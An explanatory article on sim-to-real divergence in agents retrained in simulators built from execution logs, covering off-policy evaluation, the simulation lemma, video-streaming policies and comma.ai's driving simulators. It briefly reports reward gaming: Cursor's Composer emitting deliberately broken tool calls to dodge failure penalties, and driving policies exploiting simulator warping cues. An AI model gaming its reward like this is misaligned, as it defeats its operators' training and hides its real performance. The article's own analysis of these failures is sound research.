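# Sim-to-real divergence in AI agents retrained in simulators built from execution logs

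## How a deployed agent is retrained in a simulator built from its logs

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. Examples include a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds, and programs that write and run code, set the picture quality of a video stream or drive a car. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In most current systems, the policy consists of a trained model and its operator's written instructions.

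Some operators keep records of a released agent's past runs and use them to build a simulator, meaning anything that responds to an agent's actions in place of the real environment. They improve the agent's policy inside the simulator and then release the new version. Sim-to-real divergence occurs when that version behaves or scores differently with real users than it did in the simulator.

### The loop, with a refund agent as the example

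Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, checks the courier's record and reads the shop's refund rules. It then issues a refund, asks for evidence, refuses, or hands the customer to a human. Every conversation leaves an execution log (also called a trace), which records what the agent observed, what it did and what each action returned.

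After a few months the shop has tens of thousands of logs. Its engineers use them to build a stand-in for the order database and the courier lookup. They also set up a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. Candidate versions of the agent can now hold thousands of conversations overnight without any money leaving the shop. The engineers optimise the policy against a score, such as the share of cases resolved within the rules, and test the result on cases they set aside. They then run a live A/B test, in which randomly chosen customers get the new version and the rest get the old one. If the new version meets the shop's conditions for release, it replaces the old one, and the engineers use its logs for the next round of retraining.

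Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, uses a similar process. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves Keeta's customers while an inspection process looks for failures in its conversations. Keeta uses those failures to update the model, which must then pass a simulation test and a live comparison and receive human approval. Keeta's process differs from the refund shop's in that the training examples come from logged failures and the simulator is used to test the model rather than train it. Published systems often include only some of these steps, so it matters whether the logs were real, what the simulator was used for, and whether anyone ran a live test.

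Agents are retrained in simulators mainly because trial and error on real users is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that these problems now hold agents back more than the learning algorithm does. In machine-learning engineering, a single action, such as training a model, can take days. An agent acting in a live user account can move money or do things nobody can reverse. When feedback is slow, the learner may also have updated the policy many times before a result arrives, so the result describes an outdated version of the agent. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, give a more commercial reason in *Screen Before You Serve*, where they argue that live experiments erode customers' trust by exposing them to failures.

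### Training on the logs, and learning live

A shop with good logs could skip the simulator and train on the logs directly. The simplest method is imitation, which means filtering out the bad conversations and training the model to reproduce what the agent did in the good ones. Keeta began this way, but Jiang and colleagues report that imitation left a gap in quality, concentrated in rare situations. They found that these failures appeared only once the model was serving customers and met situations its own behaviour had produced. The refund agent would have the same problem. If the new version asks one more question than its predecessor did, customers will send kinds of replies that the old logs do not contain.

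Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Terminal-Universe* that simulators have more uses than logs. A log is one fixed demonstration, no better than the policy that produced it. In a simulator, a stronger model can attempt the same task again, tests can check its answer, and engineers can set harder tasks using the same material.

An agent can also learn from live users instead of in a simulator. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with its model Composer because it considers users much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result on test suites and releases again, as often as every five hours. In a live A/B test, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase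 rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Learning from live use depends on quick feedback and tolerable mistakes. Composer usually gets feedback from its user within an hour, whereas a wrongly refused refund might surface weeks later as a complaint. Learning live also doesn't remove flaws in the score. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by emitting broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. If a refund agent learned a similar habit live, it would affect real customers.

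### The decision process and the sim-to-real gap

Researchers describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and takes an action. A transition then moves the environment to a new state, and a reward scores how well the agent is doing. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. For the refund agent, the observation is the conversation so far plus whatever the database returned, and the actions are its messages and tool calls. Some of the state stays hidden from the agent, such as whether the customer actually has the parcel. The transition covers both the customer's reply and the change in the shop's accounts. The reward might be 1 for a correctly resolved case and 0 otherwise.

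Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use these parts to sort the ways in which a simulator can differ from reality:

- Observations differ when real users make typing errors or write in another language. In one multilingual test that they cite, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, often because the model copied a Chinese value into a field that required English.
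- Actions differ when the real system offers several overlapping tools and the simulator offered one clean set.
- Transitions differ when a real lookup times out or returns half a record.
- Rewards differ when the simulator counts correct answers and ignores delay and expense.

They also give the definition of the gap, taken over from robotics. For a policy π,

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s is the policy's score in simulation and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in the real environment. A refund agent that resolves 91% of simulated cases and 84% of real ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. A positive gap means that the simulator flattered the policy.

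The gap is specific to one policy and one measure, so it can differ between two versions that an operator is choosing between. Suppose the old refund agent scored 88% in simulation and 83% live, a gap of 5 points, and the new one scored 91% and 84%, a gap of 7. The simulated improvement is 3 points, but the real improvement is only 1 because the gap grew by 2. The real improvement always equals the simulated improvement minus the change in the gap. A simulator that overstates every version's score by the same amount will still rank the versions correctly, which is why Alcobaça and colleagues hold that a simulator used for screening need not reproduce live scores exactly. It can rank them wrongly when the gap is larger for the version that scores higher in simulation.

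### Three ways to make a simulator from logs

A replay simulator plays back recorded conditions while a new policy acts. Engineers who work on networks and computer systems call this trace-driven simulation. Its central premise, which *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the exogenous trace assumption, is that the new policy's actions would not have changed the recording. For the refund agent, this is reasonable for the courier's record of a delivery, which doesn't depend on what the agent writes, but not for the customer's next message, which responds to something the old agent said. *CausalSim* shows that the assumption can also fail in less obvious cases. In video streaming, the recorded network speed depends partly on the picture quality that the old algorithm picked.

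A rebuilt environment is runnable software reconstructed from logs. Wu and colleagues build such environments for command-line agents. Their program reads a log's file operations in order and restores each file to its earliest visible version, leaving out the agent's changes so that the task starts unsolved. This recovers only part of the original workspace, because the log records only the files that the agent touched. A second agent writes the missing files and dependencies, and a third rejects workspaces that still lack enough context for the task. Real code then computes the consequences of each new action. If a rebuilt refund system paid the same claim twice, its balance would fall twice. But the code can reproduce only rules that left some trace in the logs, so a fraud check that never fired during the recording period may be missing.

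The third kind of simulator is a language world model, a language model that reads the history and the agent's latest action and predicts the text the environment would return, without running any environment code. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions across seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, leave the model's weights unchanged and give it a reference book compiled from logs and a running record of the current state. In their example of why the record is needed, an agent deletes report.txt, the terminal prints nothing informative, and many steps later the agent tries to read the file. The simulator should return an error, but a model that only continues the visible text may fail to do so because little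 in that text indicates that the file is gone. Simulated users work the same way, except that the model predicts a person's replies. A working refund simulator would probably combine all three kinds, with replayed courier records, a rebuilt order database and a language model as the customer.

### What counts as optimisation

Inside the simulator, an operator can leave the policy's weights alone or change them through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts at a task, a reward scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The Qwen Team call this "Sim RL" when a language world model supplies the responses and "Real RL" when a live search engine or terminal does.

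In selection, engineers compare several prompts or models and keep whichever does best, without changing any of the models. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues first run the current agent in the simulator to get a baseline. They then run each candidate under the same settings, score both sets of conversations with the same evaluators, and send a candidate to a live A/B test only if it meets a criterion they set beforehand.

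Both procedures are forms of optimisation because they use simulated scores to choose which policy to deploy to real users. A team might compare a few dozen prompts and models, while reinforcement learning makes a long series of small adjustments guided by the simulator, so it has many more chances to settle on behaviour that only the simulator rewards.

### What the logs leave out

The logging policy is the policy that was running when the logs were recorded, and it determined what the logs contain. If a refund agent never offered partial refunds, its logs contain no customer responses to them.

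The statistics of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from data that another policy collected, make the difficulty exact. A standard estimator, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse, needs no simulator. It takes the reward of each logged decision, multiplies it by the ratio

π_new(a | x) / π_log(a | x),

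and averages the results. The ratio compares how likely the new policy and the logging policy are to take action a in situation x. Suppose the old agent offered a partial refund in 1% of cases and the new one would do so in 50%. Each logged partial refund then counts fifty times, and a handful of customers settles the estimate. If the old agent never made the offer, there is nothing to reweight.

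Choosing actions at random while recording would cover every action, but it would require more data and make the service worse. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items and a new policy that would choose among the best ten. With logs from a policy that already concentrated on ten promising items, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations from uniformly random logs. The logs need many examples of the actions the new policy will take, but the operator may not know which actions those are when recording starts.

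The ratios multiply over several steps, so ten decisions that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a weight of 1,024. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a learned model of the environment can avoid this exponential growth if its builders fit it by a suitable method. The logs then have to cover the individual situations and actions that the new policy will meet, but not whole sequences of them, which is an advantage of simulators over reweighting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, explains why the need for coverage never goes away. A policy can do better than its data only by acting differently from its data, and this requires estimating what would happen in cases that nobody recorded.

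A simulator can also hide gaps in the logs. The reweighting formula fails visibly when an action is missing from the logs. But if the missing action is a partial refund, a language world model will still produce a fluent, plausible customer reply to it, and nothing in the reply will mark it as a guess.

### How small errors add up

If a simulator gets 2% of its transitions wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-step run contains no error is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Nearly half of the runs include at least one event that would not have happened in reality. A wrong delivery time may have no effect on a refund decision, but a wrong account balance might change it.

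Independence is a generous assumption for language world models. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake contributes to later ones (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026). Measurements in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) fit this. The paper compares two types of language model as the environment and checks whether their responses agree with the state of the simulated world. The pass rate fell from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% after step 25 for one type, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the other. A figure of 2% taken from short runs could therefore be too optimistic for long ones.

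A result called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort a policy's total score. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the version for runs of fixed length. Let H be the number of steps, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in its transitions, measured by adding up the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. Then

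|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4,

where V is the expected total reward. The transition term grows with the square of the run's length. The reason is that a wrong transition at an early step can spoil the reward at every step after it, and a longer run has both more places to go wrong and more reward left to lose. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states a looser form that is easier to remember: with exact rewards, the error in value is at most H² times the per-step transition error.

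In the 2% example ε_T is 0.04, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once as missing from the right outcome and once as added to a wrong one. With exact rewards and 30 steps, the bound allows an error of 8.7 out of a possible 30. At 100 steps it allows 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr obtain a tighter bound by tracking how much the real and simulated distributions over states overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which here is 0.98^t, as before. Their bound gives about 7.3 at 30 steps and 57 at 100. For a task scored only at the end, such as a refund case, the overlap implies that simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 45 percentage points after 30 transitions. These are worst cases, and an actual gap may be far smaller, but 98% accuracy guarantees little by itself. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*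 (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason some researchers train agents only on simulated stretches of fewer than ten steps.

The lemma compares one fixed policy in two environments, but retraining changes the policy. Lobel and Parr extend the result to a policy optimised in the simulator, showing that in the real environment it falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the bound. This holds only if the per-step error stays within its limit in every state and for every policy. Checking a simulator against its logs measures the error only in states that the logging policy visited. The survey therefore gives a second version of the lemma, with an added term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Optimisation tends to increase that departure and can steer the policy towards states where the simulator overestimates its performance.

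## Video streaming policies trained on replayed network traces

Video streaming is an early case of training an agent in a simulator built from recordings. The agent is the part of a video player that sets the picture quality. This case is also one of the best measured, because researchers later tested the resulting policies on tens of thousands of real viewers.

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks, usually two to six seconds long, and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download because it uses more data per second of video. The player downloads one chunk at a time, and the policy chooses a bitrate before each download. The player keeps unwatched video in a buffer, and the video stalls if the buffer runs empty before the next chunk arrives.

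Alomar and colleagues describe the buffer with the equation

b_next = max(0, b − s/c) + T,

where b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s is the chunk's size, c is the throughput (the speed at which the chunk arrives) and T is the chunk's playing time. The download takes s/c seconds, and the viewer watches that much video in the meantime. Suppose a four-second chunk contains 12 megabits and arrives at 4 megabits per second (Mbps). The download takes three seconds, so the buffer gains one second. At 2 Mbps the download would take six seconds, and the video would stall if the buffer held less than that.

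### Pensieve

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that picks one of six bitrates, from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbps, for each chunk of video. Its inputs are the throughput and download times of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the previous bitrate, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate and the number of chunks left. In the simplest of the three rewards they tried, the reward for a chunk is its bitrate in Mbps, minus 4.3 for each second of stalling, minus the size of any change in bitrate from the previous chunk. A one-second stall therefore cancels the 4.3 points for a chunk at the highest bitrate.

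Pensieve was trained in a simulator that replays throughput traces, which record how fast data arrived over a connection from moment to moment. For each video chunk, the simulator calculates the download time from the chunk's size and the recorded throughput, then updates the buffer. It can simulate 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes, and training took about four hours. Half of the 2,000 traces came from broadband measurements by the US Federal Communications Commission, and half from phones streaming video on Norwegian buses, trains and other transport. None came from a deployed agent that Pensieve was going to replace.

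Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh kept a fifth of the traces for testing. They played a video in a real browser while a network emulator limited the connection to the recorded speeds. Pensieve's average score was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing method. They also ran a small live test on a mobile network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston. Pensieve beat two other policies on all three. Each policy played a 193-second video ten times per network, or about half an hour of viewing.

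Researchers still use much of this design. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to keep a streaming policy's neural network able to learn. Its agent chooses from the same six bitrates, and its reward also weighs quality against stalls and changes in quality. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) uses Pensieve as a case study for analysing how trained policies behave. Since 2017, researchers have learned much more about how such policies perform with real viewers.

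### The Puffer experiment

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve on Puffer, a free website they built at Stanford that streams six broadcast television channels. Puffer randomly assigns each visit to one of several policies without telling viewers which. In about a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

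The comparison covered five policies. One was Pensieve, and another was a simple buffer rule, which permits larger chunks as the buffer fills and makes no forecasts. Two others used model predictive control, which forecasts throughput and plans the next few chunks to get the best expected score. One of these two made deliberately cautious forecasts. The fifth was Fugu, the team's own policy. Picture quality is measured in decibels by comparing the delivered picture with the original, and higher is better.

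| Policy | How its builders made it | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Predictor trained on Puffer's logs, hand-written planner | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| Model predictive control | Hand-written | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| Buffer rule | Hand-written | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning on replayed traces | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Cautious model predictive control | Hand-written | 0.12% | 16.01 |

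Pensieve's picture quality was worse than the buffer rule's. Pensieve stalled slightly less, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error, which Yan and colleagues put at 13% to 21% of each policy's stall rate. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they found that Pensieve did stall less on slow connections, but its picture quality was again considerably worse.

Yan and colleagues also repeated Pensieve's emulated test with the FCC traces. Pensieve stalled less than any other policy in emulation, but with real viewers, Fugu and cautious model predictive control both stalled less than Pensieve.

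Comparing policies in live tests takes a lot of data. Only 4% of the streams stalled, and the team calculates that reliably distinguishing two policies whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of viewing. Pensieve's half-hour runs on three networks were therefore weak evidence of how it would perform for the general public. The same noise makes reinforcement learning on live viewers very slow, because the training algorithm has to detect the effect of a slight change to one choice.

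### Why Pensieve fell short, and why Fugu did not

One possible explanation is that Pensieve was trained on FCC traces, whose spread of connection speeds differed markedly from Puffer's. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a new version on traces from real Puffer sessions and ran it for a month in early 2020 against the original, the buffer rule and Fugu. The new version performed better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu.

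Pensieve's shortfall may also be partly because it was trained for a different goal and had less information. Its reward counts bitrate, whereas the experiment measured picture quality, and the two differ because some scenes need more data than others to look good. Unlike the other four policies, Pensieve also didn't receive the picture quality of every available version of the upcoming chunks. Even its average bitrate was lower than the buffer rule's, but bitrate is only one of three terms in its reward, so this doesn't show which of the two would have scored higher on that reward.

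Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. Its neural network gives a probability for each range of times, and a hand-written planner uses these predictions to choose the next chunk. The network needs no simulator for training because every log entry records a chunk's size and how long it took to arrive. When the team replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, Fugu stalled five times as much.

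The researchers trained another copy of Fugu on data from the emulator, and with real viewers it did worse than every other policy, a result they call "horrible". Because the two copies had the same design, this is good evidence that the source of the data mattered. The age of the data mattered much less, since versions of Fugu up to 11 months old performed about as well as the one the team retrained every day on the previous two weeks' logs.

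### A full pass through the loop at Facebook

Two of Pensieve's creators also worked with Facebook on a similar policy for its website. Mao, Chen and colleagues describe the work, including a live test, in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They built a replay simulator from more than 100,000 of Facebook's own video sessions and trained a neural network in it. They also searched for reward weights that would improve quality without causing many more stalls. The trained network's choices were nearly linear, so they replaced it with a simple formula that engineers could read. In simulation, the formula raised the average stall rate by 0.8%.

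They then compared the formula with Facebook's existing policy in a week-long live A/B test of more than 30 million sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%, although Yan and colleagues point out that the change in stalls was within the statistical noise. On slow connections, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%.

These gains are much smaller than the 12% to 25% reported for Pensieve. Mao, Chen and colleagues attribute this mostly to Facebook's web viewers, who generally have good connections that leave less room for improvement. The scores also measure different things, so comparing them does not measure the sim-to-real gap. The team acknowledges that the simulated buffer behaves differently from buffers in real sessions but does not say by how much. Still, the policy trained on replayed logs outperformed a carefully tuned one in live use, so the method can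 work despite an imperfect simulator.

### How replay feeds a new policy the wrong conditions

Better traces did not fully fix Pensieve's poor performance on Puffer, probably partly because replay treats the recorded throughput as independent of the old policy's choices. An internet connection usually starts slowly and speeds up as data gets through, and it may start slowly again after a pause. A small chunk can finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed, so its measured throughput is lower than a large chunk's on the same connection.

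Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh knew about this problem. They streamed a video over an emulated 6 Mbps link at four fixed bitrates and measured lower throughput at lower bitrates. When they turned off the server setting that restarts connections slowly after a pause, they measured about 6 Mbps at every bitrate. Turning it off makes the replay assumption more accurate on servers that engineers control, but it cannot correct logs already recorded with the setting on. In *Cross-Layer Effects on Training Neural Algorithms for Video Streaming*, Gil Pereira, Schmidt and Herfet (2018) likewise found that the performance of policies trained with Pensieve depended on how the simulator was implemented and how the network controlled its speed.

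A made-up example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose a line can carry 8 Mbps, but each download loses half a second while the connection starts. Each chunk lasts four seconds and is available at 1 Mbps or 5 Mbps. The old policy always chose 1 Mbps, so the log contains only small chunks.

| | Low bitrate | High bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 4 megabits | 20 megabits |
| Real download time | 0.5 + 4/8 = 1 second | 0.5 + 20/8 = 3 seconds |
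| Throughput a real log would show | 4 Mbps | 6.7 Mbps |
| Download time when replaying the old log | 4/4 = 1 second | 20/4 = 5 seconds |

Replay gives the exact download time for the low bitrate, but for the high bitrate it gives five seconds when the true figure is three. Each high-bitrate chunk therefore removes a second from the simulated buffer, when in reality it would add one. If the buffer starts with ten seconds of video, the simulated player stalls on the seventh chunk and every chunk after that, while the real player would never stall. A policy trained in this simulator would learn to avoid the high bitrate even though the network can sustain it.

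The error also affects the policy's observations. Pensieve bases its choices on recent throughput, and after a high-bitrate chunk the simulator would report 4 Mbps when a real connection would reach 6.7 Mbps. If the old policy had always chosen the high bitrate, replay would instead make the network look faster than it is, delivering a small chunk in 0.6 seconds rather than one second. Recording more sessions with the same policy would not help, because every session would contain the same distortion.

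Alomar and colleagues found this distortion in Puffer's data. Random assignment should give every policy a similar mix of connections, yet viewers with the buffer rule and viewers with another policy, BOLA2, had different distributions of throughput. When the researchers simulated the buffer rule on BOLA2's traces, the predicted buffer levels were closer to those recorded under BOLA2 than to those recorded under the buffer rule. The predictions of a neural network trained to predict the next buffer level had the same error, because it also used the recorded throughput as a fixed input.

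Replay can also get session length wrong. Facebook's simulator ended each session when the original viewer had stopped watching, regardless of the new policy's picture quality, but in the live test watch time rose by 0.2%. On Puffer, viewers with Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average than those with other policies. The whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues do not fully understand it.

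### How CausalSim corrects the recordings

CausalSim, the method that Alomar and colleagues propose, treats measured throughput as the result of two causes. One is the policy's action, and the other is a set of hidden network conditions, such as the line's capacity and the amount of competing traffic. In symbols,

m = F(a, u),

where m is the measured throughput, a is the action and u stands for the hidden conditions. CausalSim estimates u for each moment in the log and then works out what m would have been under a different action. It still assumes that the policy cannot change u, but this is a weaker assumption than ordinary replay makes. A player's choice of bitrate affects the throughput it measures, but it doesn't change the capacity of the line.

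Simulating a new policy is difficult because a log records only one outcome for each moment. The log can be represented as a table with a row for every possible bitrate and a column for every recorded moment. Each column has one filled cell, for the bitrate the policy chose, and the simulator has to fill in the others. This problem is called matrix completion, or tensor completion when each cell holds several measurements. Standard methods need about four filled cells per column even in the simplest case. They also need the cells to be filled at random, but a streaming policy chooses its bitrate in response to earlier measurements.

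Randomised assignment of policies to viewers supplies the missing information. If a coin flip decides which policy a viewer gets, the hidden conditions have the same distribution for both policies, apart from chance. Suppose one policy always picks the low bitrate and records an average throughput of 4 Mbps, while the other always picks the high bitrate and records 6.7 Mbps. The networks are alike on average, so the difference must come from the bitrates. The simplest version of the model calculates throughput by multiplying a number for the action by a number for the hidden conditions. Throughput at the high bitrate is then always about 5/3 of throughput at the low bitrate, so a small chunk that recorded 3 Mbps would have recorded about 5 Mbps as a large one. Without random assignment, the second policy might have served people with faster connections, and the ratio would not measure the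 effect of bitrate.

Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, so the working version uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the action and the measurement. The second predicts from this estimate which policy was running. If its predictions are better than chance, the estimate still contains information about the policy, so training adjusts the first network until they no longer are. The third predicts the next state of the buffer from the current state, the new action and the estimated conditions.

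### Results and a live check

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than ten months of Puffer data from slow connections, covering over 230,000 streams and five policies. They hid one policy's data, simulated that policy on the other policies' traces, and compared the predicted distribution of buffer levels with the real one. CausalSim's average error was 53% lower than that of a hand-written replay simulator and 61% lower than that of the neural network that took recorded throughput as given. Its stall rate predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the replay simulator and 29% to 187% for the neural network.

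The advantage was largest when the old and new policies chose very different bitrates. In about 30% of the comparisons the ordinary neural network did slightly better, mostly where the two policies behaved alike and every simulator was accurate. CausalSim also ranked BOLA1 and BOLA2, two policies with similar performance, in the wrong order, so it can still mislead an engineer choosing between two close candidates.

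The researchers then used CausalSim to improve the BOLA1 policy and tested the result on real viewers. BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than the buffer rule on Puffer, and they suspected that its two settings were badly chosen. In two days they simulated more than 150 variants of BOLA1 and the buffer rule. CausalSim predicted that the buffer rule would stall 58% more than a retuned BOLA1, while the replay simulator predicted that the retuned BOLA1 would stall 34% more than the buffer rule.

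On Puffer, the buffer rule stalled 43% more than the retuned BOLA1. CausalSim correctly predicted which policy was better but somewhat overstated the margin, whereas ordinary replay would have led the team to reject a good policy. Picture quality was similar, though the margins of error were wide. The test covered only one new variant. Puffer's audience had changed since the original recordings, so the researchers could check the comparison between policies but not the predicted stall rates. They used the simulator to select settings and left training a policy in it by reinforcement learning to future work.

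### What the correction needs

An operator can use CausalSim only if it has randomised logs from several policies that behave differently. The proof of recovery requires at least as many policies as the number of actions times the number of hidden factors, so six bitrates and one factor would require six policies. The proof's conditions are sufficient but not all necessary. The neural-network version worked on Puffer with four training policies, though without the proof's guarantee. The operator must also run a new randomised trial when its network or audience changes substantially. Veritas, an alternative, doesn't need randomised data, but Alomar and colleagues note that its users must already know how hidden conditions produce the measured throughput.

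CausalSim fails when an action changes the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give the example of a policy that chooses the route data takes across the internet. A new route has different capacity and competing traffic, so the conditions estimated from the old route no longer apply. The refund agent would have the same problem, because a customer's patience is a hidden condition that the agent's messages can reduce.

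## Driving policies trained in a simulator built from recorded drives

A driving policy takes camera images as input, rather than the few numbers a streaming policy uses. Its simulator therefore has to produce what the camera would have seen if the car had been somewhere it never went. The company comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars, has built two such simulators and released policies trained in each. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises.

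*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes both simulators, which comma.ai builds from drives recorded by its users' cars. The driving policies are trained in these simulators and used on public roads. The evidence from live use is weaker than Puffer's because the company has judged new versions by how people use them, without randomly assigning versions to drivers. In this case, the logs supply the scenery and also show what a human driver did, which the training treats as the correct answer.

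### Why copying human drivers fails

The simplest way to use such logs is to train a network to predict the human's steering from the camera image. George Hotz founded comma.ai with this idea. In *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), he recalls that the car drove for perhaps ten seconds before small errors added up and it drifted to one side of the lane.

A human driving down the middle of a long, straight lane will most likely keep going straight. The same is true if the car is 10 cm off centre, because people rarely bother to correct so small an offset. A network that copies the most likely move therefore never learns to return to the centre, and wind, steering lag or rounding errors keep pushing the car away from it.

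A made-up example shows how much a small correction matters. Suppose the policy makes five decisions a second and a crosswind pushes the car 2 cm to the right between decisions. If e is the offset in centimetres and k is the fraction of it that the policy removes each time, then

e_next = (1 − k)·e + 2.

The copying policy has k = 0, so after ten seconds the car is a metre off centre. A policy with k = 0.1 settles 20 cm off centre, where each correction cancels the wind's push.

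To learn such corrections, the network needs images from off-centre positions, each paired with the right way back. Human logs contain few of these, and which ones matter depends on the mistakes the new policy makes. Goff and colleagues therefore use a simulator to train on-policy, meaning that the policy drives, ends up wherever its own errors take it, and learns the correct action from there. Unlike Pensieve's training, this training needs no reward, because the simulator supplies a correct action at every step for the policy to imitate.

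### Warping recorded images

The older simulator, which comma.ai calls reprojective, starts from a recorded image, an estimate of the distance to everything in it, and a new camera position and angle. It places each pixel at its estimated point in three-dimensional space and redraws the scene from the new viewpoint. It fills areas hidden in the original image from earlier frames or with an estimate of what was there. A simple physics model converts the policy's steering into the car's next position, and the cycle repeats.

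The correct action comes from the path the human drove. The simulated car is usually off that path, so comma.ai used model predictive control, a planning method, to work out a drivable route back to it. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025), engineers had to tune this planner carefully so that it was neither too timid nor too aggressive.

Errors in the estimated distances distort the new image. When a camera moves sideways by d metres, an object Z metres away shifts across the image by about

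f·d/Z pixels,

where f is a constant of the lens. With f = 1,000 and a move of half a metre, a parked car 10 metres away should shift by 50 pixels. If the simulator thinks that it is 20 metres away, it shifts by only 25. At a metre's displacement the error doubles. Reflections and headlights cause further trouble at night, because they do not move across the image as solid objects do.

To limit such distortions, Goff and colleagues usually keep the simulated car within 4 metres of its recorded position. That covers most steering errors, since a car 4 metres to one side has left its lane, but it leaves little room to vary speed. If the recorded car was travelling at 30 metres per second and the policy drives at 28, the two are 4 metres apart after two seconds. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the simulator could therefore provide few examples of speeding up or slowing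 down to a sensible speed, and earlier versions of openpilot did not reliably hold reasonable speeds on the highway.

### Cues that exist only in the simulator

Warping caused a worse problem in comma.ai's early experiments, when the simulator treated the whole scene as lying flat on the road. The human's path counted as correct, and images on that path needed no warping. The amount and direction of warping therefore indicated how far the policy was from the correct path and on which side. The policy learned to detect this stretching because doing so was much easier than working out where a person would drive.

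Such a policy drove well in simulation. Images from a real road are not warped, so there the policy always acted as if it were on the ideal path and never corrected its mistakes. The engineers called these policies "cheaters". This is an extreme form of sim-to-real divergence, because the policy's success in simulation depended on warping that is absent in reality. Testing the policy in the same simulator could not reveal the fault.

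In 2021 comma.ai dealt with this by limiting the information the policy received. Engineers first trained a vision network on ordinary, unwarped images to summarise each scene as a list of numbers from which another network could predict the human's path. They penalised the amount of information in the summary, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that it would keep only what helped predict the path. They then froze this network and used the simulator to train a new policy that received only the summaries. Without the penalty, the summaries still revealed how the simulator had warped the image.

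The company reported that the resulting policy worked both in simulation and on the road, and released it as an option in March 2021. A later version strengthened the measures against cheating so that the car would "hug" less when it steered without lane lines. However, a penalty strong enough to remove all warping may also remove details that a driver needs, and *openpilot 0.11* acknowledges that the risk of cheating limited how far engineers could improve the policy.

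### Generating the next image

The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. It works on images much as a language world model works on text. In the version behind openpilot 0.11, a compressor first reduces the views from two cameras to a twelfth as many numbers. A second network, with 2 billion parameters, then generates the next compressed view by removing random noise in 15 steps. It was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or nearly five years.

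At each step, this network receives two seconds of past video and the car's latest movement. It also receives one second of video from later in the recorded drive, which Goff and colleagues call future anchoring. It then produces the next image and a plan, meaning the path the car should take from its present position. The plan provides the correct action and replaces the hand-tuned planner.

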